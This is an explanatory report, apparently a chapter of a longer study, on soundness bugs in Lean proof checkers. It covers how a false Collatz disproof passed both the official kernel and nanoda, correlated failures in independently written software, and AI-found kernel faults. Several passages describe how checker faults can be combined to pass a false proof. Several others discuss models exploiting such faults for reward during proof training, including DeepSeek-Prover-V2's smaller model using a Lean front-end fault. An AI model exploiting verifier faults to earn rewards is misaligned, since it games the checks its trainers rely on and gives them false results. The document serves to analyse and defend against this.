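The auxiliary type `Aux` doesn't contain the 5, because `wrap` holds a `Chain` and no number. If the declaration had contained text instead of the 5, it would have been ill-typed, since `Labelled` requires a number, but `Aux` would have been the same. The faulty kernel checked `Aux` but not the argument it had dropped.

The kernel then restored the original expression and added the declaration to the environment, with the unchecked argument still inside. After that, it treated every part of the declaration as correctly typed. Kumar's proof used this to derive a contradiction without any axioms, so the problem could not show up in the axiom report.

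Lean's elaborator checks these arguments, so an ordinary definition could not have triggered the fault. A metaprogram had to build the declaration and send it directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the problem as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory. That is fair, because Lean's typing rules require the argument to have the right type, and the kernel failed to check it.

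But the metaprogram was needed only to build the declaration, which was then plain data and survived export. The notes to the patched release, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, warn that the fault could be exploited even through Comparator. Keeping the kernel in a separate process had fully protected against the bug that Hulin found, which Lean's developers had fixed six days earlier, but did not protect against Kumar's.

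The July fix made the kernel check the types of dropped arguments, but it left another gap in the same place. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), the kernel checked only that those arguments were well-typed, so a declaration could still hide a forbidden use of the type being defined in one of them. The August release rejects such declarations too.

### What nanoda missed

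Nanoda did check the dropped argument, but it had a different fault, which involved projections. A projection names a record type, one of its fields and the expression to take that field from.

A projection names a record type, and a checker has to confirm that the expression it is applied to belongs to that type. Old versions of nanoda didn't verify the name, so they could accept a projection that named one record type but was applied to a value of an unrelated one. Jeremy Chen reported the bug, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan reported the fault in the official kernel. The Collatz proof passed nanoda only in a version from before that fix.

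### How the two faults combined

A checker rejects a file if it finds one broken rule, so a false proof passes two checkers only if both miss every rule-breaking expression in it.

The official kernel's fault depended on where an expression stood, and nanoda's depended on what kind of expression it was. Kumar's proof put an expression of the kind that nanoda misjudged in the place where the official kernel didn't look:

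| Position of the bad expression | Ordinary type error | Projection with the wrong type name |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped argument of a nested type | Official kernel accepts, old nanoda rejects | Both accept |
| Anywhere else | Both reject | Official kernel rejects, old nanoda accepts |

The two checkers had bugs with little in common, and neither bug alone would have fooled both programs. One file still passed both because it contained an expression that one checker overlooked and the other wrongly approved. Two checkers with different bugs can therefore be relied on to stop a false proof only if no such expression exists.

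Faults that make a checker skip an expression are especially easy to combine with other faults. The official kernel would have missed any type error in the dropped argument, so an attacker could put an expression there that a second checker wrongly accepted. The Lean Language Reference likewise says that the nature of the bug allows a proof to exploit unrelated bugs in an external checker at the same time.

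Narrower faults are much harder to combine into an attack on both checkers. Himmel's bug made the official kernel give the wrong remainder for division by zero, and nanoda once accepted a false computation rule for the natural numbers. Even if both faults had existed at the same time, each checker would have rejected a proof that relied on the other's fault. To fool both, an attacker would need a single step that both programs get wrong, and these faults affect different steps.

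A skipped bad expression is useful to an attacker only if the steps from it to `False` also pass both checkers. A third checker with neither fault would have stopped the Collatz proof, since it would have checked the argument and detected the bad projection.

This changes the arithmetic of the earlier argument. If an attacker has an independent one in ten chance of knowing a usable fault in each of two checkers, the chance of knowing one in both is one in a hundred. The attacker's success rate would then be zero if the faults could never be combined and one in a hundred if they always could, which is still a tenth of the rate against a single checker. The true rate lies between these limits, and the Collatz case is a reason to put it closer to one in a hundred than de Moura's argument suggests.

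### Whether the faults were really unrelated

*Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, attributes both faults to the official kernel. According to the advisory, that kernel also failed to check that the type named in a projection matched the value. If so, the two programs shared a mistake, and the account of two unrelated bugs is wrong.

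The fix is evidence against this. It made the official kernel check the dropped argument, which would have achieved nothing if the kernel could not recognise a mislabelled projection. However, the official kernel did not check these names in every operation. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists a later change that makes it compare the type names when it compares two projections. The developers class that change as hardening, not as a fix for a soundness bug. Most likely, both programs failed to check the type name in a projection, but in different operations, and only nanoda's omission let it accept the bad expression outright.

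### Had the model seen the nanoda report?

Chen's report and the nanoda fix came a few days before Kumar published his repository. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but, according to the post-mortem, he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner suggested that the two discoveries came close together because models strong enough to find such bugs had become available.

The report was too recent to have been in the model's original training data, unless the dates are badly wrong. If the model had seen the report, it probably found it while working, through a web search or in nanoda's public repository. It could also have found nanoda's fault without the report, by trying candidate expressions on a copy of nanoda until the program accepted one that it shouldn't have. The official kernel's fault would have determined exactly where to put the result.

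Lean's release of 22 July, which fixed the bug that Hulin had found with a model's help, gives some support to Breitner's suggestion. That makes three faults in two checkers within about a week. But this doesn't show how Kumar's model found the fault in nanoda, and the sources don't identify that model.

How much protection a second checker gives depends partly on whether the model had read the report of the nanoda fault. If it had, it needed to find only one new fault because the other was on a public list of repaired faults, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the false disproof. If the model found both faults itself, one AI-assisted project could successfully attack two separately written programs, and updating nanoda would have helped only because Chen happened to find the same fault first.

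### Did independent checking work?

De Moura's answer is yes, because the attack needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, and users who ran current versions of both checkers were safe. The dates support him, since nanoda's fix was about four days old when Kumar published. Anyone who tested the disproof that day with an up-to-date nanoda should have seen it rejected.

Critics argued that a false proof had passed two checkers, which is the failure a second checker is supposed to prevent. Paulson opened his post on Machine Logic with this point.

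The developers are right about 25 July, but their defence depends on a margin of days. Until Chen's fault was fixed, the newest version of nanoda accepted the bad projection and the newest official kernel ignored it, so the same proof published two weeks earlier would have passed the current versions of both programs. Although one bug was not enough to defeat independent checking, it had still failed for readers who rely on two acceptances, and lucky timing hid this failure.

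The two checkers had different bugs in July, yet both accepted the false proof. Press coverage still presents the case for several kernels as if different bugs were enough. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a November article in the Hindustan Times about a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, says that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

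The Riemann claim also shows how much can now depend on the checkers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and has no conventional written explanation. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative expressed confidence in the proof after confirming its statement and running independent checkers. A false proof of something most mathematicians already believe would attract less suspicion than a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, particularly one that names no counterexample.

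### Old checkers and copied code

After the July case, "checked with nanoda" means little without a version number. VulnCheck lists every Lean 4 release before 4.32.2 as affected, along with the first release candidate for 4.33.0. It rates the fault as medium, 6.8 out of 10, on a scale designed for computer security. The rating reflects the need for an attacker to get someone to run a hostile file, which is an obstacle when the target is a stranger's computer. That obstacle is absent in a training system that compiles a model's proofs, because the system routinely runs the model's files.

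Breitner's arena now includes the reduced proof as a 59-kilobyte export file. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* lists results for 19 entries. Fifteen reject the proof, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, while one declines it and another crashes. The two that accept it are version 4.28.0 of the official kernel and parse-only, which presumably does no checking.

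People still have reasons to use old versions. A proof written for one release of Lean may not compile in the next, and a laboratory may want to keep its checker fixed during a training run so that rewards stay comparable. DeepSeek was still using Lean 4.9.0 for the model it released in April 2025. If the checker is frozen, the model can look up every fault that the developers have since repaired and described in public. Even after an update, someone has to recheck the proofs that the older checker accepted, which is easier if they kept the export files.

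No version of Lean4Lean would have helped in July. According to the post-mortem, it had the same bug as the official kernel because its handling of inductive types is a port of the official code. A false proof could therefore have passed both checkers by exploiting that bug alone.

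## Faults that supposedly independent checkers share

The false Collatz disproof combined two different faults, one in each checker. An attacker needs only one fault if both checkers share it. Lean4Lean shared the official kernel's bug in July because Carneiro had ported the code, but programmers who have never seen each other's work also make the same mistakes. In the 1980s, software engineers measured how often this happens, when they hoped to make critical control systems safer by running several versions of a program and taking a vote.

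### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

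Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more versions should have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255:

| Versions that failed on the same test | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
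| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced these failures to their causes in *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. The researchers thought that writing the versions in different programming languages would not have helped much, because the difficulty was in the problem itself.

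Algirdas Avizienis, who had pioneered the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues disputed the experiment. They argued that the students had too little experience and that Knight and Leveson had not followed the development rules meant to prevent shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence, and that their critics' own experiments had also used students. They had never claimed that extra versions were useless. In a companion study, a majority vote among three versions failed about 19 times less often than a single version did on average. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed nearly 500 times less often.

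The developers of Lean checkers are less isolated from one another than those students were. They can read the official kernel's code, discuss difficult cases on the same chat server, and use the same public tests to fix their programs.

### Why separate teams fail together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published a mathematical explanation in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They imagined all the programs that developers might write from a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the chance that a program picked at random from this population fails on x, so hard inputs have a high θ.

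If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a particular input x is θ(x)². To find how often both fail on a random input, one takes the average of θ² over all inputs, written E[θ²]. With p for the average of θ, which is the failure rate of a single version, the result is:

```
P(both fail)  =  E[θ²]  =  p² + Var(θ)
```

If two versions each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, they fail together with probability p². Var(θ), the variance in difficulty across inputs, is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, the two versions fail together with probability greater than p², even if the teams never communicate.

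Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs have θ = 0.3 and that no program fails on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.3 per cent of inputs, so p = 0.003. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.003² of inputs, or 9 in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.3², or 900 in a million, which is 100 times higher. For three versions, the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 10,000. Each additional version cuts the rate of joint failure to 30 per cent of its previous value, rather than to the 0.3 per cent expected under independence.

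Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* to teams that deliberately use different methods. If method A makes some inputs hard and method B makes others hard, each input has two difficulties, and the formula becomes:

```
P(both fail)  =  E[θA·θB]  =  pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)
```

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the example above, suppose that a second method also has θ = 0.3 on 1 per cent of inputs. If the two methods share no hard inputs, the two versions never fail together, which is better than independence. If the methods share half of their hard inputs, the versions fail together on 450 inputs in a million, still 50 times the independent estimate.

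Littlewood and Miller's result supports using a checker with a different design, such as one that rebuilds inductive types from simpler ones. A developer who follows the official kernel's approach in another programming language will probably find the same things hard that its developers did.

### One shared bad input is enough

These formulas average over inputs that arrive at random, as radar readings do. But training pushes a model towards inputs that earn a reward, so a rare bad input matters if the model can find it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight versions failed together on only two tests in a million, but an attacker who knew either input could send it every time.

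For proof checkers, it is therefore more useful to ask whether there is any false proof that all of them accept. Suppose that the logic has ten features that are hard to implement, and that each developer has a 30 per cent chance of getting any one of them wrong. Suppose also that if every developer gets the same feature wrong, one false proof will pass all their checkers. The chance that such a proof exists is then:

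| Number of checkers | Chance that at least one feature fools them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 24% |
| 5 | 2.4% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attack. Two checkers could both judge every theorem in Mathlib correctly and still be more likely than not to share a fault. Extra checkers help unless some feature is so hard that nearly every implementer gets it wrong. The calculation leaves out attacks like Kumar's, which combine different faults, so it understates the risk.

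### Copied code

Checkers derived from the same code can share its faults. Lean Kernel Arena describes Lean4Lean, a port of the official kernel, as "not really an independent implementation". In February 2026, Lean4Lean, the official kernel and nanoda were the only complete checkers in the arena, according to *Kernel Arena Update* (Breitner, 2026). Lean users therefore had only two separately written programs that could check everything.

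Copies of nanoda inherit its faults in the same way. One copy, sonanoda, is an experimental version that skips some type comparisons to save time. A June copy of Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* shows that it rejected two valid tests because its parser requires entries to be numbered in order without gaps. In the November results, nanoda declined the same two tests. This restriction does not affect soundness, but a soundness bug would pass to a copy just as easily. Nanoda once accepted two of the arena's false proofs, and anyone who had copied the code before its developers fixed it would have needed to make the same fixes.

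A checker rewritten in another language may keep the same design. The entries con-ron, con-agua and con-leche are written in Rust, x86-64 assembly and Lean, respectively, yet they give the same result on all 277 tests in Lean Kernel Arena's November table. These tests include the 30 corner cases, where developers are free to choose, and nine other tests that all three entries decline. By comparison, the official kernel and nanoda disagree on five corner cases. The three entries' matching results and similar names suggest that they are versions of one design.

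### The same mistake made twice

Lean's developers fixed three more faults that allowed a proof of False in September 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models and reported them. One was in the runtime and two were in the kernel, adding to the five kernel faults known up to July. Only a deliberately constructed input triggers any of the three.

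Nanoda also accepted the false proof behind fix 14807. This fault involved proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Suppose one proof of a proposition contains the number 0 and another contains the number 1. If a user could extract the numbers, the equality of the two proofs would give 0 = 1. Lean's kernel therefore prevents users from extracting data from a proof.

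To apply this rule, the kernel has to determine whether a type is a proposition, which it does by calculating the type's own type. This calculation sometimes got stuck, and the kernel then treated the type as a non-proposition and skipped the rule, when it should have rejected the term. The false proof used this bug to extract data from a value that also counted as a proof.

This is an easy mistake to make, because a function that returns only yes or no has no obvious way to report an undecided result. Bailey may have made it independently, or he may have followed the official code, since there was little else to follow. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean, a port of the official kernel, did not have the fault, even though Bailey's separately written checker did. A program's ancestry is therefore only a rough guide to its faults. The official kernel also contained a second copy of the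 faulty check, which its developers had to repair separately.

Nanoda caught the false proofs behind fix 14806. That fault came from how the official kernel stored earlier comparisons. In some of Lean Kernel Arena's corner cases, a checker accepts that a = b and b = c but rejects a = c. According to the arena's *Test "corner-cases/alg-conv-trans-acc-left"*, a checker can confirm that a = b when given both expressions, but would never produce b by itself. All 34 entries that finish the matching test of a = c reject that equality.

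The official kernel used to group expressions as it found them equal. After confirming a = b and b = c, it would accept a = c, which it would have rejected if it had checked that pair first. This was dangerous because the answer could change while the kernel was processing a declaration, even though accepting a = c was not itself an error. A crafted input used such a change to get a recursor whose type and computation rule did not match, and derived `False` from it. An OpenAI agent built two different exploits of this kind, and nanoda and lean-inductive-models rejected both. The kernel now records only the exact pairs it has compared.

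The checkers therefore responded quite differently to the three faults in the official system:

| Fix | Fault | Nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14806 | Earlier comparisons changed later answers | Rejected both false proofs | Not reported |
| 14807 | A stuck calculation counted as "not a proposition" | Accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the fault |
| 14838 | A counter in the runtime overflowed | Not affected | Runs on the same runtime |

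### Shared runtimes, libraries and compilers

Two checkers with no code in common can still depend on the same software. Lean's runtime counts the references to each object so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. The count had 32 bits, and a crafted input could make it overflow and wrap round. The runtime could then free an object that the official kernel was still using. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of False. Fix 14838 freezes an object whose count overflows, so that the runtime never frees it.

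According to the Lean Language Reference, the fault did not affect kernels built without Lean's runtime. Nine of the arena's 36 entries depend on that runtime: two versions of the official kernel and the seven entries written in Lean. The same file might not have triggered the fault in all nine, because each program creates different objects in memory. Proving Lean4Lean's source code correct would not have ruled out the fault, because such a proof does not cover the runtime. Carneiro acknowledged there are reasons not to use Lean for a truly independent verifier.

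GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, is another shared component. Lean's developers now require version 6.3.0 or newer because bugs in earlier versions could, in rare cases, make Lean produce unsound results. Nanoda avoids this risk by using a separate Rust library, but a checker written in another language may still share GMP with the official kernel. For example, the standard Haskell compiler normally uses GMP for large integers.

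Sharing a compiler is harder to avoid. Thirteen of the 36 entries are written in Rust, whose standard compiler uses a set of tools called LLVM to generate machine code. Clang, the C compiler that comes with Lean, also uses LLVM, so nanoda and an official kernel built with Clang share it. Faults in LLVM can cross between languages. For years its optimiser relied on a C++ rule that a loop with no visible effect must eventually end. Rust has no such rule, so LLVM could miscompile correct Rust programs until its developers dealt with the problem in 2021. Nobody has reported a false proof that depended on this fault.

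A compiler can also be deliberately corrupted. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that it inserts a hidden password whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that the compiler inserts both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
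3. The attacker builds this compiler, then restores the original source code.

A compiler can be corrupted so that every new compiler built with it is corrupted too, even though the source code contains nothing wrong. The same attack could make a compiler insert a fault into every proof checker it recognises.

David Wheeler developed a defence called diverse double-compiling and described it in full in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It requires a second compiler that does not contain the same hidden change. The user compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden change and always produces the same output from the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. Wheeler applied the method to the widely used GCC compiler and to a deliberately corrupted compiler,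 where it exposed the hidden change.

Rust already has a separately written compiler, mrustc, that could serve as the second compiler. Lean's compiler is written mostly in Lean, so the same test would require another program that can compile Lean. A model in training normally has no access to the compiler that built its checker, so for a laboratory the danger of Thompson's attack comes mainly from whoever supplies the software. A model might, however, find accidental compiler faults.

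### The export file and the missing specification

All the checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena read the same export format, which can lead their developers to make the same mistake. For example, any checker that trusts the recursor rules or the shortcut flag in the file will accept the same forged entry. The arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a kernel written from scratch that rederives both. This removes those two sources of shared error, although kiota must still read the rest of the format correctly.

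The lack of a complete written specification has a similar effect, because developers who study the official kernel instead can copy its mistakes. Lean Kernel Arena's `constlevels` test comes from a mistake of this kind. One function in the official kernel was written on the assumption that it could always unfold a definition, but the unfolding failed if the file gave the wrong number of universe levels, and this corrupted the kernel's memory. According to the arena, the test is also meant for other kernels that closely follow the official one's logic.

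A developer who wants an explanation instead of code is likely to turn to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by Bailey, who also wrote nanoda. An expert's account is useful, but a misunderstanding in it could end up in several checkers whose developers never looked at nanoda's code.

The official kernel's rules also change. Its developers recently made it reject declarations that apply the type being defined to anything other than its declared parameters. The arena's corner case `nested-nonuniform-param` appears to test this rule. In November, 17 entries rejected the declaration, 17 accepted it and two declined. The arena's maintainers know of no danger in either verdict, but the even split shows that the checkers' developers had little guidance. Such disagreement can be useful, because an attacker cannot assume that every checker made the same choice.

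### Coincident errors in the arena

The November results allow a rough test of independence. Of the 97 invalid proofs, 14 fool at least one of the 36 entries and seven fool at least two. These are the seven:

| Invalid test | Entries that accept it |
|---|---|
| `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested` | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, metalean-slow, metalean-fast, lazylean, vow-lean-kernel |
| `rec-rule-proof-irrel` | nanoclo, nanoclo-fortran, lazylean |
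| `nested-name-capture` | metalean-slow, metalean-fast, nanoclo-fortran |
| `nested-rec-rule-nfields` | metalean-slow, metalean-fast, nanoclo-fortran |
| `nested-rec-hijack` | metalean-slow, metalean-fast, rpylean |
| `const-level-arity` | canonical-min, rpylean |
| `inductive-undeclared-universe` | vow-lean-kernel, nanoclo-fortran |

Six entries accept the first test, but they probably come from only four projects, with code in Rust, Fortran, Lean, C++ and Vow, a new language. The two metalean entries have the same version code, so they almost certainly come from one project. The two nanoclo entries are probably related as well, although the only evidence is their names. Judging by the test's name, all four projects mishandle the computation rules of nested types when proofs count as equal. The metalean entries and vow-lean-kernel correctly reject the simpler version of the same test.

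Even after combining the related entries, at least two projects fail each of the seven tests. Counting every pair of projects that accept the same invalid proof gives 12 coincidences, compared with about two expected if the projects had made the same number of errors independently. Nearly half of the invalid tests are tutorial exercises that hardly any entry gets wrong, which makes coincidences among the others more likely. Excluding them raises the expected number to about four, still only a third of the actual number.

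Eckhardt and Lee's model explains the pattern well, because the tests differ greatly in difficulty. At least one entry wrongly accepts each of the five invalid tests with "nested" in their names, compared with nine of the other 92. On average, entries accept about 9 per cent of the nested tests and about 0.4 per cent of the other invalid tests. The official kernel's failure in July was also in its handling of nested types.

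These numbers are better evidence about new checkers than about established ones. In November, neither the official kernel nor nanoda accepted any of the 97 invalid proofs, including tests whose names suggest they come from the September faults. But developers repair a checker once a test exposes a fault, so the current table doesn't show faults that checkers used to share. Fix 14807, for example, dealt with a fault that the two most widely used checkers had shared until a few months earlier.

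### Checkers written by the same AI models

Lean Kernel Arena grew from five entries in February to 36 in November, including programs in COBOL, Solidity and TeX. AI systems probably wrote much of this code, although the results table does not record who or what wrote each entry. One entry that accepts the nested test is written in Vow, which is designed for AI agents, according to the arena.

AI assistance makes an extra checker easier to write, but it may also make that checker less independent. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study did not test proof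 checkers, so it is only indirect evidence that models would make the same mistakes when writing a kernel.

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, ten checkers written by one model are ten draws from the same population, whatever programming languages they are written in. If the model gets a particular feature wrong 30 per cent of the time, five of its checkers will all get it wrong about once in 400 cases. If the model gets the feature wrong 90 per cent of the time, all five will get it wrong in 59 per cent of cases, and adding five more checkers from the same model would only reduce that to 35 per cent.

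A laboratory could reduce this risk by giving each model a different design to implement, instead of asking for the same kernel in another language. For example, one checker could derive everything it can from the constructors, and another could translate inductive types into simpler ones. The laboratory could also withhold the official kernel's code from the models, although that code may already be in their training data.

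## Whether AI bug-finding favours attackers or defenders

OpenAI's internal models found the three faults that Lean's developers repaired in September 2026. A model being trained on proofs could have come across the same faults and been rewarded for exploiting them. In April, Gopinathan argued in *Who Watches the Watchers* that the cost of finding security bugs was collapsing. That helps both attackers and defenders.

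Defenders need to repair a fault only once, and the repair protects every user who updates. A laboratory can also use its best model to look for faults in a kernel before it starts a training run. But an attacker needs just one unrepaired fault in the version the target runs, and attackers can learn from a public repair how to break older versions. The attackers could also be people. Someone could in principle have used Hanson's January "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem to claim bounties on TheoremMarketplace, a site that pays for formal proofs.

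### How often people found soundness bugs before AI

The developers of Coq, now called Rocq, keep a list of critical bugs found in stable releases since version 8.0 (2004). Sozeau and his MetaRocq colleagues put the average at about one a year. The list also includes unfixed bugs, among them a buffer overflow on large records and memory corruption from evaluating ill-typed terms.

The list rates each bug's risk partly by whether someone could exploit it by accident. That made sense when the users were honest. The designers of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, did not want to trigger a particular Coq bug and were very unlikely to do so by mistake without anyone noticing. A model that gains from a bug could trigger it deliberately, so the chance of an accident is a poor measure of the risk.

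Isabelle has had inconsistencies too. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that it let a user define a constant using a type that itself depended on the constant. This circular definition made the constant true exactly when it was false. Later versions check for such circularity. A commenter in a Hacker News thread posted by RebelPotato mentions a different fault, in Isabelle's multithreading. Some threads continued on the assumption that a stuck proof would succeed, so Isabelle could report success when the proof had not succeeded.

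By contrast, nobody had reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel by the time it was retired. This is weaker evidence of soundness than it sounds. Suppose a kernel has ten faults and ordinary use has a 1 per cent chance of exposing each one in a given year. The chance of six years without a report is then 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. A clean record is therefore quite likely even for a kernel with ten faults, if nobody is attacking it. The commenter who found soundness bugs in Metamath verifiers blamed the same lack of attention.

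### Stérin's search with Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, who founded a collaborative project on the busy beaver problem in computability theory, used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof checkers for ways to prove False. With some help from experts, the search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. If the seven Rocq proofs came from seven different faults, the search found as many faults in Rocq as users had previously reported in about seven years.

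The experts' help makes it harder to say what the model could do alone. Someone who knows a kernel well can point to its fragile parts and recognise when a failed attempt is close to working. A model in training doesn't have this help, but it gets far more attempts and a pass-or-fail result for each one.

The counts depend on how much effort went into searching as well as on how many faults exist, so they don't show that Lean's kernel is much sounder than Rocq's. If two kernels had ten faults each, and a day of searching had a 5 per cent chance of finding any given fault, ten days on one kernel would find about four faults, while one day on the other would most likely find none. A fair comparison would need the same model, the same number of attempts and equally knowledgeable help for each system. Even then, the results could be skewed if the model's training data covered one system's code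 better.

The search found no bugs in Lean, but later events showed that this result meant little. Going by VulnCheck's list of affected versions, the fault behind the false Collatz disproof was already in the kernel in March, and the search missed it.

Rocq's faults did not end with Stérin's experiment either, although some of those that became public later in the year may overlap with his. Three of them have entries in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software:

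- OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) describes a fault in the guard checker, which decides whether recursive functions stop. It let an argument that could grow pass as one that shrinks. The fault entered with Coq 8.20, and Rocq 9.2.0 fixed it.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* (2026) describes another guard-checker fault, in which a function inherited information that Rocq had not verified. The demonstration uses two axioms, but they are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the checker. In late August a fix existed but had not gone in.
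- OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* (2026) describes a fault in universe levels, the ranks that prevent a type from containing itself. Rocq stopped enforcing one constraint between levels, which brought back a known paradox. Rocq's report on assumptions showed nothing unusual.

Two of the three faults are in the guard checker, whose correctness MetaRocq's soundness proof assumes. The repair for the universe fault took some time to reach users. Vasilev (2026) opened a tracker for the fault at Fedora, a Linux distribution, on 24 August, and Fedora closed it on 6 October with packages of Rocq 9.3.0.

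### The Lean fixes of July to September 2026

The table below lists the soundness fixes in Lean's kernel and the trusted code around it over these three months. It draws on the release notes, including the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.0* (2026). A dash means the notes don't include that information.

| Fix | Release | Finder | Model used | Comparator affected? | Time to repair |
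|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14498: stray variables in opaque definitions | 22 July | Hulin | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | – |
| 14577: unchecked arguments in nested types | 28 July | Kumar, reported by Gopinathan | Unnamed | Yes | One hour from report to fix |
| 14607: further checks for stray variables (possible soundness issue) | 10 August | – | – | No | – |
| 14609: fault in the module system | 10 August | – | – | No | – |
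| 14613: unrecognised propositions | 10 August | – | – | Yes | – |
| 14616: clashes with the kernel's internal names | 10 August | – | – | No | – |
| 14806: comparisons that depended on earlier ones | 14 September | Selsam | OpenAI internal models | Probably | – |
| 14807: stuck calculations | 14 September | Selsam | OpenAI internal models | Probably | – |
| 14838: overflow in the runtime | 14 September | Selsam | OpenAI internal models | – | – |

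Comparator would probably have passed the false proofs behind 14806 and 14807 to the official kernel, which had the faults. This is an inference. Somebody ran Nanoda on those proofs, and Nanoda reads only export files, so the proofs must have survived export.

Leaving out the doubtful 14607, Lean's developers repaired eight soundness faults in under two months, six of them in the kernel itself. In the previous five years, people had publicly documented only a handful. The number rose because people and models were looking harder, not because the official kernel got worse in July.

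The August fixes probably came from a review the developers carried out after the Collatz case, since the fixes' numbers closely follow 14577. The same release contains six other kernel changes that the developers do not count as fixes for known soundness bugs. On the evidence so far, Comparator's separate process is worth having, because only two of the five clear soundness faults fixed in July and August could get through it.

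The Collatz fix was quick, which favours defenders, but its speed may not be typical because Gopinathan had already reduced the problem to a short example and the false disproof was public. Lean's developers needed five days to finish repairing the string fault that Trail of Bits found. That fault is not in the table because it was outside the kernel.

### Whether the pool of bugs is shrinking

Each repair leaves one fewer bug, unless it adds another. Rute argued in May 2025 that proof assistants need not always have bugs. Rute thought careful design could shrink the code open to attack to a small, heavily inspected core, with other checkers and occasional translations into other logics as extra protection.

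According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel now type-checks the recursors it generates for each inductive type. It also checks that every computation rule returns a result of the right type, since a rule can make sense on its own and still return the wrong type. If a future mistake in generating recursors would once have allowed a proof of False, the kernel may now reject the declaration instead. Such checks can stop faults that nobody has found yet, so they are more valuable than a repair to one known fault.

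New code can add faults as fast as people remove old ones. Coq 8.20 introduced the guard-checker fault when Coq was already a mature program with a public list of earlier mistakes. In Lean, the fix for the Collatz fault left a smaller gap in the same place, which the developers closed in August. The three September faults were found after the August review, which most likely missed them.

One way to estimate how many faults remain, borrowed from ecology, is to have two teams search the same version separately and compare their lists. This is better than counting discoveries, because a falling count may only mean that people have stopped looking. If each team finds six faults and three are on both lists, the first team found half of the second team's faults. This suggests that it found about half of all the faults and that the total is about 12. If the lists have nothing in common, many more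 faults probably remain. Easy faults tend to be on both lists, so the estimate is usually too low. This calculation won't work for the Lean discoveries, because the developers repaired each fault before the next search.

For a laboratory, the practical risk is that its model finds a fault that defenders have missed. Suppose that a kernel has n faults, that defenders find and repair each with probability d before training starts, and that the model finds each remaining one with probability a during the run. If all these chances are independent:

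```
P(the model finds an open fault)  =  1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ⁿ
```

With ten faults and a = 0.1, the risk is 65 per cent if nobody searches beforehand. It falls to 40 per cent if defenders find half the faults and to about 10 per cent if they find nine in ten.

Assuming that attackers and defenders find faults independently is too pessimistic if both use the same model, because they will tend to find the same faults. A search before training then removes the faults that the model would have been most likely to exploit. This protection doesn't last if the model improves during training or a stronger one replaces it. A company training the best model in the world has no stronger model to run the search beforehand, so it would have to repeat the search during training.

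### Whether a model has exploited a kernel bug in training

No one appears to have published a case of a model exploiting a kernel fault while training on proofs. The closest documented case is DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose smaller model learned to use a fault in Lean. But Rute stressed that this fault was in Lean's front end and that the false theorems never reached the kernel. No one outside DeepSeek knows whether the model's written reasoning showed signs of cheating. Rute thought the model might have treated the faulty step as a legitimate part of the proof.

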